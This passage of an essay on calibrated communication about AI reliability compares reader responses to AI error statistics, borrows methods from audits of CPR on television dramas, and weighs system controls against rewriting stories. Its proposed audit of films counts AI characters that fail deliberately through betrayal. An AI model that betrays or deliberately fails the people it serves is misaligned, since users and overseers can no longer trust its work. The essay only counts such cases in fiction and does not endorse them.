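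| Description | What a reader would probably do | Time lost per 100 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reassuring: "The best AI models now get up to 98% of simple questions right." | Skip every check | 180 minutes |
| Alarming: "Even the best AI models can't reliably handle one in seven easy tasks." | Check everything, or stop using AI | 200 minutes if they check everything |
| Calibrated: "On simple questions chosen to trip up AI, the best models get about 3 in 100 wrong, mostly about pictures, so look at the picture yourself before acting on the answer." | Check the answers about pictures | About 149 minutes |

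The calibrated sentence does best because it shows readers where to focus their effort. But this result depends on how long each check takes. If a check takes ten seconds, as counting coffee mugs does, checking everything would waste only about 17 minutes. The alarming sentence would then work better than the calibrated one, as long as it didn't scare readers away from AI altogether.

The consistency figure matters more to someone who wants to leave a model unsupervised. A shopkeeper who sees a chatbot correctly count the boxes in one photograph might let it count the stock every night. That shopkeeper most needs to know that a model can answer one question correctly and fail on a very similar one. The shopkeeper would learn much more from trying the model on several dozen of the shop's own photographs than from any published average.

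These predictions assume that readers believe the sentences and act on them, which an experiment with planted errors could test.

### What television resuscitation can teach auditors of fiction

Medical researchers have been comparing fiction with reality for 30 years. In 1996, Susan Diem, John Lantos and James Tulsky watched 97 episodes of *ER*, *Chicago Hope* and *Rescue 911* and found 60 attempts at cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), the emergency treatment for someone whose heart has stopped. About 67% of the patients appeared to survive until they left hospital. According to *A critical review of the factors leading to cardiopulmonary resuscitation*, real hospitals consistently reported survival rates below 20%.

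The television patients were younger than real ones, though, and more of them had injuries. *Depiction of Resuscitation on Medical Dramas* separates the causes and still finds that characters whose hearts stopped for medical reasons were 4.6 times as likely as real patients to survive with good brain function, and those with injuries were nine times as likely.

Later audits have used the same method on Brazilian and Chinese television. In *Cardiopulmonary resuscitation in Brazilian medical television shows*, 43.3% of on-screen patients who had a cardiac arrest in hospital survived, compared with 17.4% in Brazilian studies of real patients. The difference for arrests outside hospital could be due to chance because the programmes showed only six. Zhou and Feng (2026), in *Cardiopulmonary resuscitation in Chinese TV dramas*, found 39 resuscitations in 159 episodes and recorded the cause, the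 place, who performed CPR and what happened to the patient.

A similar audit of AI characters could start with the year's most-watched films and series. Coders would note each time an AI character states a checkable fact or attempts a task whose result the audience learns. For each one, they would record the kind of task, whether the AI succeeded, whether any failure was deliberate, whether a person checked, and whether the check found anything. Two people would code the same scenes separately to see how often they agree.

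Suppose coders find 400 such tasks and the AI characters fail at 12, nine through betrayal and three through honest mistakes. Excluding the betrayals, the rate of honest mistakes is three in 391, or about 0.8%. A real assistant that errs on 5% of comparable tasks would make honest mistakes more than six times as often as the fictional ones. Coders who only counted friendly and hostile robots would miss this difference and might class the films as alarming.

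Real-world figures to compare with the fictional ones would be difficult to find. Hospitals record who survives, but there is no register of AI errors across everyday tasks, and some fictional tasks, such as piloting a starship, have no real counterpart. Auditors would have to limit the comparison to tasks that current systems also do, such as answering questions or recognizing faces, and state the date of the figures. They could measure the share of scenes in which somebody checks an AI's work without an outside benchmark. This measure would identify stories like *The Gifted*, whose published descriptions don't mention anybody inspecting the AI.

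An audit that finds a gap between fiction and reality doesn't show that viewers believe the fiction. Most people do overestimate survival after CPR, and researchers have named television as one cause. But *A critical review of the factors leading to cardiopulmonary resuscitation* also reports that talking to a doctor has only a small effect on whether patients want CPR. Correcting a mistaken belief about AI may similarly change behaviour less than auditors hope.

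### Should anyone hold stories to this standard?

The four requirements should apply to people who make claims about real products, such as sellers, reporters and officials. Novelists should be exempt, since they may want a flawless robot for a story about grief. An audit of many works of fiction can still show what audiences are seeing without demanding anything of a particular writer. Fiction can also be accurate and draw a large audience. *Evaluating cardiopulmonary resuscitation in “The Pitt”* describes a medical drama known for its authenticity that reaches more than 10 million viewers in the United States.

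A more serious danger is that a company or government might use calibration as an excuse to control stories. In January 2000, the magazine *Salon* revealed that the White House drug policy office had let American television networks sell advertising time they owed the government if they put anti-drug messages in their programmes. Officials reviewed some scripts in advance. Viewers had no way of knowing any of this. Many probably agreed with the messages, but a government with that power could just as easily have promoted something false.

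AI companies have an interest in calm audiences and campaigners against AI in worried ones, so neither should decide what counts as calibrated. Independent researchers could publish their sample, coding rules and results so that critics can repeat the count. Writers would remain free to ignore the findings. This would also be much safer than paying for corrective plots, especially since films seem to have only small effects on what people believe about AI.

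### Keeping an account current

AI's reliability can change substantially in the time it takes to make a film. Survival after CPR has improved slowly, and only about a quarter of patients now survive a cardiac arrest in hospital, so a count from the 1990s is still roughly informative. Kelly and colleagues chose their initial questions in May and June 2026 because leading models had failed on them, but by November the best models answered nearly all of them correctly. If a film had gone into production that May with an accurate error rate for AI, the figure would have been out of date before the film's release.

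Figures on an AI's performance belong where the company can update them, such as on the product's screen, with the date and model version. An old figure may be too high or too low, because an upgrade can improve performance on one task and worsen it on another. Stories are better suited to showing lasting habits, such as having someone else check the calculations for a bridge before it opens. Such a habit can also become wasteful, but that takes longer than a few months.

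Warnings also lose their effect with repetition. The disclaimer in Bo and colleagues' experiment worked on the logic questions, but each participant answered only four questions, so the experiment can't show how people respond after seeing the same warning 400 times. A warning that appears only with riskier tasks should stay effective longer than a permanent line at the bottom of the screen, because users can tell from it which tasks are riskier, while the permanent line appears with every answer, good or bad.

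Encountering repeated failures may keep people alert better than repeated warnings do. Airports already use this approach with software that inserts fake images of weapons into real baggage X-rays and then tells screeners whether they caught them. A company could do the same for employees who review AI output, as long as the software revealed each planted error before anyone acted on it. Planting errors in ordinary chatbot users' answers without their agreement would be harder to defend, since they came for correct answers.

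### Changing the system instead of the story

Product designers can also change what the system allows without trying to change what people believe about it. Some cars use a camera to check that the driver is watching the road, and Cadillac restricts Super Cruise to mapped roads. Limits like these work even on drivers who know the system only from its advertising.

The evidence for such changes is better than the evidence for changing stories, mainly because researchers have measured what people do. In a 1996 experiment by Raja Parasuraman and colleagues, participants caught more of the automation's failures after temporarily taking manual control of a task that a computer had been doing. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* lists cognitive forcing and second opinions among the methods that helped people rely on AI appropriately. It also cites a study in which showing people the AI's uncertainty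 had no effect. Overall, the review counts seven positive results, five negative and six that showed no clear effect, and only two of its 22 studies used participants with relevant expertise.

People also adapt to controls. In a study IIHS reported in 2024, 14 people who each drove a Tesla for a month learned to respond to the car's attention reminders quickly enough to keep the reminders from escalating. Drivers can trigger a sensor with a quick tug on the wheel without watching the road closely. In December 2023, Tesla recalled more than two million cars in the United States to strengthen Autopilot's safeguards. Within five months, regulators were investigating whether the update was adequate, because updated cars had still crashed. The controls may still have helped, since nobody knows how many crashes there would have been without them.

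For a company with a limited budget, the best first step is probably to restrict the system where it fails often and require a check before serious, irreversible actions. A practice exercise with real failures comes next, because small experiments suggest it can change how people monitor a system. Rewriting the advertisement is cheap and worth doing, particularly for a new product that buyers can't yet judge from experience. There is little reason to expect a commissioned film to help.

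However, someone has to decide to install system controls. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* emphasizes that safe use depends on both AI systems and the people responsible for operating them. Uber, for example, had removed several safeguards before the Tempe crash. A calibrated account may therefore do the most good when it reaches a manager or regulator deciding which safeguards to keep.
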